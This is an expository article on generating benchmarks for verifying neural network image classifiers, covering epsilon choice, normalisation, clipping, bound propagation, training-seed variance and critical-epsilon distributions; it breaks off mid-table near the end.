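# Benchmark generation for verifying neural network image classifiers: how instance choice affects verification results

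## How a dataset image becomes a verification instance

A neural network image classifier takes the pixel values of an image, computes a score for each class, and outputs the class with the highest score. A change to the pixels that a person would hardly notice may be enough to give a wrong class the highest score. Testing cannot rule this out for a given image, because there are far too many possible small changes to try. Neural network verification instead treats the question as a mathematical problem. A verifier is a program that takes a network and a set of allowed inputs, then tries either to prove that the network outputs the correct class for all of them or to find one for which it does not.

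Researchers use shared sets of test problems to compare verifiers and measure how robust networks are. The best-known set belongs to the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), which has run every year since 2020. The choice of problems affects the results. The same network can look robust or fragile depending on how large a change to each image is allowed, and a verifier that does well on one selection of images may time out on most of another.

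*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) defines an instance as a single problem consisting of a network, a property the network should have, and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances, such as one classifier of handwritten digits with 100 images and a time limit for each. The 2026 competition had 30 benchmarks with 3,618 instances in total. Some instances concern aircraft controllers or power grids, but many start from a labelled image in a public dataset.

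### Local robustness and the margin

For image classifiers the property is usually local robustness: every image close enough to a given one gets the same, correct class. To make "close enough" exact, write x₀ for the image, y for its label and ε (epsilon) for the largest change allowed to any single pixel value. The allowed inputs then form a box around x₀:

B(x₀, ε) = all x with |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

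Mathematicians call this measure of distance the ℓ∞ norm. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) illustrates it with a handwritten 7. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.2 covers every version of the digit in which no pixel changes by more than 0.2, even if all of them change. It does not cover the same digit with one white dot on the black background, because that pixel changes by far more than 0.2.

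The margin measures how far ahead the correct class is. If f_k(x) is the score of class k, the margin is the smallest lead of the correct class over any rival:

m(x) = minimum over k ≠ y of ( f_y(x) − f_k(x) )

*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) defines a network as robust at x₀ exactly when the minimum of m over the whole box is greater than zero. The inequality is strict, so a tie between the correct class and another counts as a failure.

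Under this definition, if the network misclassifies the original image x₀, the instance is false at every ε, including ε = 0. The image always lies in its own box, and m(x₀) is zero or negative, so x₀ itself is a counterexample. Such a result reflects the network's accuracy and gives no information about its robustness.

*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) defines the property by the network's prediction instead of the label. It requires only that every input in the box get the same class as x₀, whether or not that class is correct. A misclassified image can therefore count as robust if the network gives the same wrong class throughout the box. Two studies could run the same verifier on the same images at the same ε and report different numbers of robust images, so a reader needs to know whether the property uses the label or the predicted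 class.

### From test set to instance

*The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) reproduces several of the recipes that benchmark authors follow, most only a few lines long. One benchmark, mnistfc, uses MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in 28 by 28 grey pixels, and three fully connected networks with 2, 4 and 6 layers of 256 neurons. It pairs 15 correctly classified images, drawn at random from the test set, with every network at ε = 0.03 and again at ε = 0.05, which makes 90 instances. The time limit is two minutes for the smallest network and five for the other two.

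The first step is to choose a network, because its size, type of neuron and training method all affect how hard a proof will be. The "eran" benchmark of the same year compared two MNIST networks. One used ReLU neurons, which pass positive values on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, and the other used smooth sigmoid neurons. The perturbation was 0.015 for the ReLU network and 0.012 for the sigmoid network, so the raw counts of proved instances are not directly comparable.

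Some benchmarks sample images from the dataset at random, and others take the first hundred in the file. Nearly all then drop the misclassified images, because any tool could refute the resulting instances by running the network once. ResNet-2B, a network in the 2021 competition, classified 69.25% of images correctly on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. Without the filter, about 31 of every 100 random images would have produced such an instance. The remaining images depend on the network. The cifar2020 benchmark starts with the same 100 images for all three networks and drops each network's misclassified images separately, so an image may be used for one network but not another.

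Then the author sets ε and decides which mistakes count. Most benchmarks use an untargeted property, under which no other class may score as high as the correct one anywhere in the box. The Marabou team's 2021 CIFAR-10 benchmark used a targeted property, which rules out only one wrong class, the next in the dataset's numbering. For a photograph of a cat, that class is deer. A proof then shows that no allowed change makes deer score higher than cat, but some allowed change might still make dog score higher.

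The network and the property are stored in separate files so that every tool can read them. The network goes into an ONNX file, a common exchange format for trained networks, and the property into a text file in a language called VNN-LIB. *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNNLIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) argues for a common standard of this sort, and the competition has required both formats since 2021. The VNN-LIB file lists the conditions an input would have to meet to be a counterexample to the property, and the verifier determines whether any input meets them all.

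The documentation of CTRAIN's *abCROWN* module, part of a software library for training and checking robust networks, prints code that does this conversion. For each pixel it writes an upper and a lower limit. For the output it writes one condition with an alternative for every wrong class: that class scores at least as high as the correct one. An MNIST image yields 1,568 pixel limits and nine alternatives. For a toy network with a single input at x₀ = 0, two classes and ε = 0.8, the complete file has six lines:

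```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
(declare-const Y_1 Real)
(assert (<= X_0 0.8))
(assert (>= X_0 -0.8))
(assert (or (and (<= Y_0 Y_1))))
```

X_0 is the input, Y_0 is the score of the correct class, and Y_1 is the score of the rival class. The last line uses "less than or equal", so a tie counts as a counterexample. This matches the definition of robustness, which uses a strict inequality.

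The word "Real" in the file leaves unclear whether the verifier should account for rounding. Computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds, while many verifiers reason as if the network used exact real numbers. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) points out that version 1.0 of the language had no way to specify which was intended. Version 1.0 also lacked a formal syntax, and tools came to accept incompatible variants. Version 2.0 requires the file's author to declare a number type. Choosing "real" explicitly permits the verifier to ignore rounding, and the author accepts that a proof may then fail for the program that actually runs.

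The last part of an instance is its time limit, which often has little to do with the problem. VNN-COMP caps the sum of a benchmark's time limits at six hours, so an author can have six instances of an hour each or a hundred of 3.6 minutes. The 90 mnistfc instances use exactly six hours, with 30 limited to two minutes and 60 to five. A traffic sign benchmark in the 2026 competition also uses six hours, with 45 instances at 480 seconds each. An author who wants more images must give each one less time, which will leave some instances undecided that a longer run would have settled.

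### What a stated ε means

To interpret an ε value, the reader must know the scale of the pixel values. Image files store brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255. Most papers rescale this to the range from 0 to 1, which is why ε values such as 2/255, meaning two steps of brightness, are so common. The traffic-sign benchmark lists its ε values as 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15. On a scale from 0 to 1, even an ε of 1 would allow every possible image, so these values must refer to the 0-to-255 scale. An ε of 15 is then equivalent to about 0.059 on the 0-to-1 scale.

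Normalisation causes a subtler problem by changing the scale on which perturbations are measured. Many networks take pixel values from which the dataset's mean has been subtracted and which have then been divided by its standard deviation σ. A change of ε in brightness becomes a change of ε/σ in the network's input, so the benchmark's author has to convert the limit. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026), a study of classifiers for images made from financial data, makes this conversion explicitly, keeping the limit fixed in raw brightness whether or not the network takes normalised inputs.

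A tutorial for CTRAIN that evaluates an MNIST network at ε = 0.1 shows how much the conversion matters. Normalisation changes the pixel range from 1 to about 3.25 (−0.4242 to 2.8215), so a brightness change of 0.1 becomes 0.325 in normalised units. If an author used 0.1 in the normalised box without converting it, the instance would test a brightness change of only 0.031, roughly 8 of the 255 steps instead of 25. The network would look much more robust than it is, and the published ε would still be 0.1. For colour images, σ usually differs between the red, green and blue channels, so one raw ε becomes three different widths.

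The CTRAIN code uses two versions of ε, one in the file name and the comment at the top of the file, and the other to calculate the box. Anyone who reuses such files should check the actual pixel limits rather than rely on the file name.

Pixel brightness also has a minimum and a maximum, so if an image has black pixels, a box that extends ε in both directions contains points that are not images. The usual remedy is to clip the box to the valid range, as *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* (2019) does by writing each pixel's interval as [x − ε, x + ε] ∩ [0, 1]. At ε = 0.1, a black pixel's interval is then [0, 0.1], half its unclipped width. Most pixels in an MNIST image are black background, so clipping halves their intervals.

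Clipping only removes inputs from the box, so it can turn a falsified instance into a verified one but never the reverse. Two benchmarks with the same networks, images and ε may therefore have different correct answers if only one author clipped. Clipping also affects attacks and random noise. *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling* (2020) points out that whenever clipping changes a value, the perturbation that reaches the network is smaller than the one the experimenter specified.

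Earlier editions of the competition treated ε as slightly inexact, accepting counterexamples that exceeded the stated limits by a small tolerance to allow for rounding. Ladner and colleagues explain that they dropped this tolerance for the inputs in 2026 because a wider box is a different problem, and an instance with no counterexample at the stated ε may have one just outside it. Under the old rule, a tool that proved the property and a tool that refuted it could both have been right.

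### Proofs, counterexamples and timeouts

A verifier can return one of three results. "Unsat", short for unsatisfiable, means that no input meets the conditions in the VNN-LIB file, so the property holds and the instance is verified. "Sat" means that the tool has found an input that meets them, so the instance is falsified. Anybody can check this counterexample by running the network on it. If the tool reaches neither result before the time limit, the result is a timeout. Some tools also stop early and report "unknown", which for most purposes is equivalent to a timeout. Neither a timeout nor an "unknown" is evidence for or against robustness, and how a study counts these undecided instances can considerably change the main figure it reports.

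Finding a counterexample usually takes less computation than proving that none exists. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at a point in the box, computes which way to change each pixel to reduce the margin, takes a small step that way, and moves the point back into the box if it has left. It repeats this many times, stopping if the margin becomes negative. If it never does, PGD usually restarts from other random points. Even when PGD fails, a counterexample may still exist elsewhere in the box.

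A proof must cover the whole box at once, which bound propagation does by starting from the lower and upper limits of every pixel. It computes guaranteed limits for each neuron, layer by layer, ending with a lower limit for the margin. If that limit is positive, the proof is complete. The simplest version keeps only an interval for each neuron. CROWN, a widely used refinement, uses linear functions of the input as limits, which preserve some relations between neurons that intervals lose. If a ReLU's input has the same sign throughout the box, the ReLU is always on or always off and causes no loss of precision. The method must approximate unstable neurons, which are on for some inputs in the box and off for others.

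Bound propagation alone is incomplete because its bounds may be too loose to prove a true property. A complete verifier will decide every instance given enough time, at least in exact arithmetic. Complete verifiers usually use branch and bound. The verifier picks an unstable neuron, treats "on" and "off" as separate cases, and computes tighter bounds for each. It keeps splitting undecided cases until it has proved them all or found a counterexample. Each additional neuron it splits can double the number of cases, which is why complete verifiers also run out of time.

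The VNN-COMP 2026 results give a rough measure of what the splitting adds. One entrant, SuperSimple, runs a PGD attack, then CROWN and a version of CROWN with optimised slopes, but does no splitting. On the competition's main track it found 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines similar bounds with branch and bound, found 1,182 counterexamples and 1,982 proofs. SuperSimple thus found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. Part of the gap has other causes, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and took part in fewer benchmarks.

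### A network with two neurons

All of this can be followed by hand on the toy network from the six-line file. It has one input x and two ReLU neurons, one of which receives x and the other −x. The correct class scores 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), and the rival class always scores 0, so the margin is

m(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

The image is the single value x₀ = 0, where the margin m(x) is 1. Only the first neuron is on when x is positive, and only the second when x is negative. In both cases m(x) = 1 − |x|, so the smallest margin in the box from −ε to ε is 1 − ε, which occurs at both ends.

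Interval bounds do not get that far. The input of each neuron can lie anywhere between −ε and ε, so each output lies between 0 and ε. Treating the two neurons separately, the method has to allow for both of them reaching ε at once, which gives a lower limit of 1 − 2ε. No actual input does this, because x and −x cannot both be positive, but the intervals no longer contain that information. Three values of ε lead to three different situations:

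| ε | Interval bound, 1 − 2ε | True minimum, 1 − ε | Answer | Work needed with interval bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | verified | one pass |
| 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.2 | verified | a case split |
| 1.2 | −1.4 | −0.2 | falsified | a search for a counterexample |

At ε = 0.4 the bound is positive, which completes the proof. At ε = 0.8 the bound is −0.6, so the method cannot rule out a counterexample, although none may exist. Branch and bound then splits the box at zero. For x between 0 and 0.8, the second neuron is off and contributes nothing, and the first contributes at most 0.8, so the margin is at least 0.2. By symmetry, the same bound holds for the other half. The instance is therefore verified, with three bound computations instead of the one needed at ε = 0.4.

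At ε = 1.2, the input x = 1.2 has a margin of −0.2 and refutes the property. PGD finds it easily unless the attack starts exactly at x₀ = 0. Common software sets the slope of a ReLU to zero there, so the gradient is zero and the attack doesn't move. From a random start anywhere else, it moves straight to one end of the box, which is one reason attacks use random restarts.

Changing only ε has changed both the correct answer and the effort needed to find it. The answer changes from robust to not robust at ε = 1, the critical epsilon of this image. For interval bounds, the hard instances lie between 0.5 and 1. Below that range a single pass proves robustness, and above it a counterexample is easy to find. Every tool would do well on a benchmark made of such images at ε = 0.4, and a benchmark at ε = 1.2 would mostly test the attacks.

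The hard range also depends on the tool. CROWN replaces ReLU(z), for z between −ε and ε, with the line (z + ε)/2, which is never below it. Adding the lines for x and −x cancels x and leaves exactly ε, so CROWN obtains the true minimum 1 − ε and proves the case ε = 0.8 without any splitting. But linear bounds can be too loose in other cases. Troxell and colleagues use pairs of neurons of the form ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c) with b larger than c. The difference can never be negative, but a method that bounds the two neurons separately may fail to prove this. With b = 0.5, c = 0 and s between −1 and 1, CROWN's usual choice of lines gives a lower limit of −0.5, and even the best choice gives −0.25. A large network contains thousands of neurons related in similar ways, and these small losses add up.

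The same pattern appears in full-sized networks. In 2021, before choosing the ε for their benchmark, the α,β-CROWN team ran a PGD attack and plain CROWN on two CIFAR-10 networks at two values of ε. The share of images that survive the attack is an upper bound on the share that is robust, and the share that CROWN proves robust is a lower bound. The difference between the two bounds is the share of images that neither method can decide.

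| Network | ε | Survives PGD | Proved by CROWN | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-2B | 1/255 | 62.24% | 57.16% | 5.08% |
| ResNet-2B | 2/255 | 54.82% | 26.88% | 27.94% |
| ResNet-4B | 1/255 | 69.75% | 23.28% | 46.47% |
| ResNet-4B | 2/255 | 61.41% | 0.24% | 61.17% |

The team chose 2/255 for ResNet-2B and 1/255 for the larger ResNet-4B, to get "the appropriate level of difficulty". They then kept only images that were correctly classified and on which the attack had failed. Going by the table, plain CROWN should fail to verify about half of the remaining images for ResNet-2B and two thirds of those for ResNet-4B. If the team had swapped the two values, it would have failed on 8% of the ResNet-2B images and practically all of the ResNet-4B images. Readers would have formed a very different idea of what CROWN can do, even though the networks and the pool of images were the same.

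### What the author of a benchmark decides

By the time a verifier starts, someone has already made these decisions:

- which networks to include, and how to train them, down to the random seed;
- which images to draw, and whether the misclassified ones stay in the count;
- whether ε is the same for every image, differs between networks, or is fitted to each image separately, and in which pixel units it applies;
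- whether any wrong class counts as a failure or only a chosen one;
- whether to remove instances that a quick attack refutes or a quick bound proves, which makes a benchmark harder but also less typical of the dataset;
- how long a tool may try, and what an undecided instance counts as afterwards;
- whether to take images from a dataset as they come, to derive harder instances from existing ones, or to construct instances whose correct answer is known in advance;
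- how many instances of each kind to put together, which can decide which tool comes out ahead.

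## Networks that differ only in training: the AISoLA 2023 experiment and the 2026 seed study

Two benchmarks could use the same architecture, images and ε, with networks of equal accuracy, and still differ greatly in difficulty because their networks were trained differently. The training routine is therefore part of benchmark generation, even when the benchmark author downloads a network that somebody else trained.

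### The AISoLA 2023 experiment

In *Empirical Analysis of Benchmark Generation*, a chapter from the AISoLA 2023 conference, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson (2023) tested this by varying regularisation, weight initialisation and the random seed. Regularisation discourages overly complicated solutions during training, for example by penalising large weights. Initialisation is the rule for drawing the starting weights. The seed is the number that starts the random number generator, and it determines which starting weights the rule produces and usually the order of the training images.

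The experiment used two datasets, MNIST and MedNIST (a collection of small medical scans). The networks for both datasets had the same architecture, except that some layers had different numbers of weights because MedNIST images measure 64 by 64 pixels instead of 28 by 28. One of the initialisations drew every weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01. He initialisation, a common rule for ReLU networks, uses a standard deviation of √(2/n) for a neuron with n inputs. For 200 inputs this is 0.1, ten times as large.

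Manzanas Lopez and Johnson arranged the runs as a Latin hypercube design. Suppose there were three regularisers, three initialisations and three seeds. Training every combination would take 27 networks per dataset. A Latin design trains a balanced selection, in which every setting appears equally often. In its strictest form each setting appears once, so three networks would be enough. The related Latin square needs nine:

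| | Initialisation A | Initialisation B | Initialisation C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulariser 1 | seed 1 | seed 2 | seed 3 |
| Regulariser 2 | seed 2 | seed 3 | seed 1 |
| Regulariser 3 | seed 3 | seed 1 | seed 2 |

Each regulariser in this example is judged by the average of its row. Every row contains each initialisation and each seed once, so no regulariser gets a better set of them than another. The drawback of this saving is that each cell holds only one network. If regulariser 2 did unusually well with initialisation C, the table could not show whether the two work well together or whether seed 1 happened to give a good result in that cell.

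The chapter concludes that some training routines make formal verification easier. In 2026, Le and Cao measured how much verification results change when only the seed changes. The more they change, the less one can trust a comparison between routines.

### What the verifier computes

The code for the AISoLA experiment is in the repository of NNV, a MATLAB tool from Vanderbilt University. NNV performs reachability analysis: it computes the set of outputs that the network can produce from the allowed inputs, then checks whether any of them gives a wrong class the highest score. It represents these sets as star sets, which Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, define as

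Θ = all x = c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ for which Pα ≤ q

For an image, c is the original picture, each v changes one pixel, and the condition Pα ≤ q limits each α to between −ε and ε. A greyscale MNIST image so starts with 784 variables and a greyscale MedNIST image with 4,096. A linear layer turns one star set into another without losing precision, but unstable neurons cause difficulty.

NNV has two ways of dealing with them. The exact method splits the set in two at each unstable neuron and follows both parts. Johnson (2024), in *Neural Network Verification in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS)*, gives an example network with three inputs and seven hidden layers of seven neurons. Its exact output set has 1,250 separate pieces. The 49 neurons have 2⁴⁹ conceivable on-off patterns, about 560 trillion, so even a network this small could have produced far more pieces.

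The approximate method keeps a single star set and encloses the possible input-output pairs of each unstable neuron in a triangle. The triangle also contains pairs that the neuron cannot produce, which enlarge the output set. If the enlarged set includes a wrong answer, the tool returns "unknown", because the network may never give that answer. VeriVITAL's *Medical Imaging*, a tutorial from the group that develops NNV, then advises trying a smaller ε, which checks a smaller range of perturbations, or the exact method, which may take much longer.

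### From regularisation to loose bounds

For a neuron in the first layer one can work out exactly when it becomes unstable. Let z₀ be its input, before the ReLU, on the original image, and let w be its weights. If every pixel can change by up to ε, the neuron's input ranges over

z₀ ± ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ = |w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|

The worst change moves every pixel in whichever direction its weight makes harmful, so the absolute weights add up. The neuron is unstable when |z₀| is smaller than ε‖w‖₁. (Clipping pixels to the valid range can narrow this somewhat.)

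A neuron with 784 inputs might have ten weights of size 0.5 and 774 of size 0.01. On a real image, the ten large weights mostly determine its pre-activation, because the contributions of the small ones largely cancel. The absolute weights sum to 12.74, so if z₀ is 0.8 and ε is 0.1, the pre-activation ranges from −0.474 to 2.074 and the neuron is unstable. If training had set the small weights to zero and z₀ were still 0.8, the sum would be 5, the range would be 0.3 to 1.3, and the neuron would always be on.

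L1 regularisation, which penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, tends to remove small weights in this way. L2 regularisation penalises the sum of their squares, so it mainly reduces large weights and leaves many small ones. A neuron with 784 weights whose squares sum to 1 can have absolute values that sum to anything between 1 and 28. Two networks with equally small weights by the L2 measure may therefore differ greatly in how many neurons are unstable.

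However, smaller weights alone do not make a neuron more stable. Halving all of a neuron's weights and its bias (the constant added to its input) halves both z₀ and the width of the range, so the neuron is exactly as unstable as before. Regularisation helps a verifier only if it reduces the neuron's sensitivity relative to the distance of z₀ from zero.

Each unstable neuron also makes the approximation looser. If its input ranges from −a to u, the top of the triangle lies up to au/(a + u) above the true output, which is 0.39 for the neuron above. The next layer multiplies these errors by its own weights, so its neurons have wider ranges and more of them appear unstable. To limit this accumulation of error, *VNN* (2023) uses a method that makes a network sparse, meaning that many weights are zero, while requiring it to keep its accuracy and robustness. Verifiers can then prove robustness for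 more images. Sparsity also helps exact solvers, because fewer nonzero weights make the optimisation problems smaller.

### More robust, or easier to prove robust

A training routine can raise the number of proofs in two ways. It may produce a network that tolerates larger input changes, or one whose tolerance is no greater but easier to prove. The toy network with margin 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) and x₀ = 0 can show each effect separately. Halving its two output weights while keeping the constant 1 increases the tolerance. Removing the second neuron instead leaves the tolerance unchanged but makes it easier to prove.

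| Margin | Critical epsilon | Interval bounds prove robustness below | Interval bound at ε = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) | 1 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| 1 − ½ReLU(x) − ½ReLU(−x) | 2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1 − ReLU(x) | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |

At ε = 0.8, interval bounds fail to prove robustness for the original network but succeed for both variants, with the same lower limit of 0.2. A benchmark that counted proofs at this ε would rate the variants as equal improvements, but only the first is more robust than the original. At ε = 1.2, the first variant still classifies every allowed input correctly, while the second misclassifies x = 1.2. Some tools make the reverse change, rewriting a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify.

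Loose bounds alone can greatly reduce the number of images that a verifier proves safe. Tumlin and colleagues compared two verification methods on the same MNIST network and 100 test images, allowing small errors in the weights of one layer instead of changes to the pixels. With errors of up to 0.2% of the layer's weight range, NNV's new method proved the classification safe for 69 images, and an older method proved it for 13.

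In real networks the two effects usually occur together. In the neuron with 784 weights, removing the small weights narrows the range of values that the neuron actually takes, which both makes the network less sensitive and removes the triangle. *VNN* notes that sparsity also acts as regularisation and makes the networks more robust. A higher count of verified images cannot by itself show which effect was larger.

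An attack helps to distinguish greater robustness from easier proofs, because it gives an upper limit on true robustness. If a new training routine raises the verified share above the old routine's upper limit, the network must have become more robust on those images. If the verified share rises but the attack succeeds as often as before, easier proofs are the likelier explanation. The two measures can rank networks in opposite orders. In the α,β-CROWN team's 2021 trial at ε = 1/255, ResNet-4B withstood the attack on more images than ResNet-2B, but CROWN proved it robust on far fewer.

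### Ten seeds, one training routine

Le and Cao kept the training routine fixed and changed only the seed. They trained ten small four-layer residual networks on MNIST and another ten on Mars Frost, a set of photographs of the Martian surface that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory labelled according to whether they show frost. They reduced the Mars images to MNIST's format. Training stopped once test accuracy reached 99.4% on MNIST or 84% on Mars Frost. They then ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images for each network, with five minutes per instance.

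The ten MNIST networks had nearly the same accuracy, with a mean of 99.468% and a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points, but their verified shares varied more. The last column of the table gives the correlation, across the ten seeds, between the number of proofs on the first 50 images and on the other 50.

| Dataset | ε | Mean verified, of 100 | Standard deviation between seeds | Correlation between halves |
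|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6 | 22.3 | 0.989 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3 | 28.9 | 0.986 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3 | 20.5 | 0.966 |
| Mars Frost | 0.0003 | 77.3 | 6.0 | 0.834 |
| Mars Frost | 0.0005 | 67.5 | 4.9 | 0.416 |
| Mars Frost | 0.0006 | 62.1 | 5.9 | 0.311 |
| Mars Frost | 0.0007 | 55.8 | 6.3 | 0.455 |
| Mars Frost | 0.0008 | 48.4 | 6.0 | 0.576 |
| Mars Frost | 0.0009 | 39.1 | 11.8 | 0.733 |

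The gap between the best and worst MNIST seeds reached 83 images out of 100. Chance in the choice of images cannot explain this gap, because every network was tested on the same images, and a seed that did well on one half of them also did well on the other half.

The choice of ε magnifies the spread, though, because modest differences between networks can produce large differences in the number of images verified at a single ε. Between 0.006 and 0.008, the MNIST mean falls by about 30 images for every 0.001. A network whose critical epsilons were all 0.001 larger than average, or about 14% at ε = 0.007, would gain roughly 30 images, which is about one standard deviation. The published tables do not divide the unverified images into counterexamples and timeouts, so it is unclear how much of the spread comes from robustness and how much from ease of proof. Because training stopped at an accuracy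 threshold, some networks may also have trained for longer than others, which would add to the differences.

The Mars Frost results look quite different. If each network's results on different images were independent, the standard deviation would be at most 5 images out of 100. At five of the six values of ε, it was between 4.9 and 6.3. These seeds hardly differ in overall verifiability, so there is little difference that could persist from one half of the images to the other. Le and Cao interpret the weak correlations as a sign that a seed that does well on one set of images may not do well on new data. That is a sensible warning, but with ten networks a correlation of 0.311 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.4 to 0.8.

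They also compared the spread with the gains reported in 11 papers on making networks certifiably robust. The largest gain in each paper was between 2.04 and 9.85 percentage points, and none of the papers gave a confidence interval. For MNIST, the standard deviation between seeds exceeds all of these gains, and a chi-square test leaves practically no doubt about this. The evidence for Mars Frost is weaker. The spread is below 8.5 points at every setting except ε = 0.0009, where it is only just significantly larger than a gain of 8.5 points (p = 0.046) and not significantly larger than one of 9.85 (p = 0.17).

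Another reason for caution about this comparison is that Le and Cao trained their networks with an ordinary loss that rewards only correct classification, whereas the 11 papers propose methods designed to produce certifiable networks. Such methods might well reduce the variation between seeds. Nobody can tell whether they do from papers that report a single number, which supports the call for confidence intervals either way.

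Le and Cao do not name a minimum number of seeds or images. They describe their ten seeds as a starting point and recommend large, diverse and unseen test sets. Their figures can be used to estimate how many seeds are needed to detect a true gain of 9.85 points between two training methods, with an 80% chance of success at the usual 5% significance level. The standard formula gives about 135 seeds per method for a standard deviation of 28.9, about 23 for 11.8, and about six for 6.0. On MNIST, more images would not make up for too few seeds, because they would only make the measurements of the same few networks more precise.

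Variation between seeds also affects how to interpret a Latin design. In the nine-network example, each regulariser's average is taken over three networks. If seeds varied as much as on MNIST at ε = 0.007, the difference between two such averages would have a standard error of about 24 points, and only a very large effect of regularisation would be detectable. With Mars Frost's usual spread of 6 points, the standard error would be about 5 points.

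### One trained network per architecture

Many benchmarks include only one trained network per architecture. If tools prove fewer instances on the deepest of the three mnistfc networks, for example, the reason may be depth, the seed, or how training went. The result holds for those three networks, but the benchmark would need several networks of each architecture to show the effect of depth.

Variation between networks affects comparisons between tools less, because all the tools run on the same networks. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) checked this by training 16 randomly initialised MNIST networks for each of three architectures and plotting the average number of verified images with the standard deviation across networks. Its two new bounding methods performed well across networks and values of ε. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) compared ways of approximating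 ReLUs in certified training, where the loss uses guaranteed bounds. The changes it tested, one at a time, included four other initialisations, L2 instead of L1 regularisation, doubling and halving the learning rate, and smaller training sets. The ranking of the approximations stayed fairly consistent.

A tool ranking can still change if the training routine changes what makes the instances difficult. Very sparse networks favour a tool that exploits sparsity, and networks with few unstable neurons need little branching in branch and bound. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018) accounted for this by training two MNIST models with the same architecture, one with L1 regularisation and one without, and generating 100 instances for each.

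Testing more networks need not take more computing time. Under VNN-COMP's six-hour limit, an author can test one network on 100 images or ten networks on ten images each, with the same time per instance. If seeds varied as they did on MNIST at ε = 0.007, an estimate of the architecture's average verifiability would have a standard error of about 29 points with one network and about 10 with ten. Spreading the images over ten networks would help much less on data like Mars Frost, where the seeds mostly differed by little more than chance.

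## One epsilon for every image: critical radii of MNIST classifiers

Most benchmark authors choose the same ε values for every image. The mnistfc benchmark, for example, pairs each image with 0.03 and 0.05. But images differ in how much change they tolerate, and the limit for each image is called its critical epsilon. A single ε may be far below one image's critical epsilon and far above another's, and the result for each instance shows only whether ε was above or below it.

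In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) measured critical epsilons for 12 MNIST classifiers often used in verification research. All 12 are fully connected ReLU networks with three to nine layers and test accuracies from 75.7% to 99.6%. For each network, the team took the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images and dropped those it misclassified, which left 2,301 network-image pairs in total.

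### Searching for the critical epsilon

The box for a smaller ε lies inside the box for a larger one, so a network that is robust at one ε is robust at every smaller ε, and a counterexample at one ε is also a counterexample at every larger ε. Any verifier can therefore find the critical epsilon by binary search, which tests the middle of the remaining range and discards the half that the result rules out.

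Bosman and colleagues searched a grid of 200 epsilon values from 0.001 to 0.399, in steps of 0.002. They ran two queries in parallel, at points that divide the remaining range into three roughly equal parts. Suppose an image's critical epsilon is 0.05. The first two queries test ε = 0.133 and ε = 0.267. As soon as the verifier finds a counterexample at 0.133, the program cancels the second query because it is no longer needed. The next two queries return a proof at 0.045 and a counterexample at 0.089, so the critical epsilon lies between those values. The search ends with a proof at 0.049 and a counterexample at 0.051, and the team records the lower value, 0.049.

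Timeouts widen this interval. If the queries at 0.051 and 0.053 both run out of time and the smallest ε with a known counterexample is 0.055, the recorded value is still 0.049, but the true one could be anywhere between 0.049 and 0.055. The recorded values are therefore lower limits. (On small networks, mixed-integer programming can compute the exact radius instead.)

Each query had an hour of processor time. For these 12 networks, only 61 of the 2,301 searches (2.6%) had a timeout or another error between the largest verified ε and the smallest falsified one. Missing answers still made the searches longer. An ordinary binary search over 200 values needs at most eight queries if every query returns an answer, but on the training images it needed 12.7 on average. Running two queries at once shortened the average search from 2.7 hours to 1.9 but used 25% more processor time.

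### The share of robust images at a fixed epsilon

An image is robust at ε if its critical epsilon is at least ε. The distribution of critical epsilons therefore gives the share of robust images at any ε, while a benchmark with a single ε measures that share only at that value.

For 11 of the 12 networks, all except net_256x4, the measured values were compatible with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. Bosman and colleagues used a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which is based on the largest gap between the measured and theoretical cumulative curves. With fewer than 100 images per network, such a test can miss moderate departures from the log-normal shape. When the team repeated the comparison for five networks with 400 other images, the test no longer supported the log-normal. They attribute this to the test being too strict for large samples of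 values on a grid. It may also be that the log-normal is only a good approximation and the larger sample was big enough to show it.

The approximation gives a simple formula. Let m be the median critical epsilon and σ the standard deviation of its natural logarithm (not the pixel standard deviation used in normalisation). Then ln ε* is normal with mean ln m and standard deviation σ, where ε* is the critical epsilon, and

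share robust at ε = P(ε* ≥ ε) = 1 − Φ((ln ε − ln m)/σ) = Φ(ln(m/ε)/σ)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. For an illustrative network with m = 0.02 and σ = 0.5, setting ε to half the median gives ln(2)/0.5 = 1.39, and Φ(1.39) is about 0.92. The last column of the table gives the share of images whose critical epsilon is within 10% of the chosen ε.

| ε | ln(m/ε)/σ | Robust images | Critical epsilon within 10% of ε |
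|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.39 | 92% | 6% |
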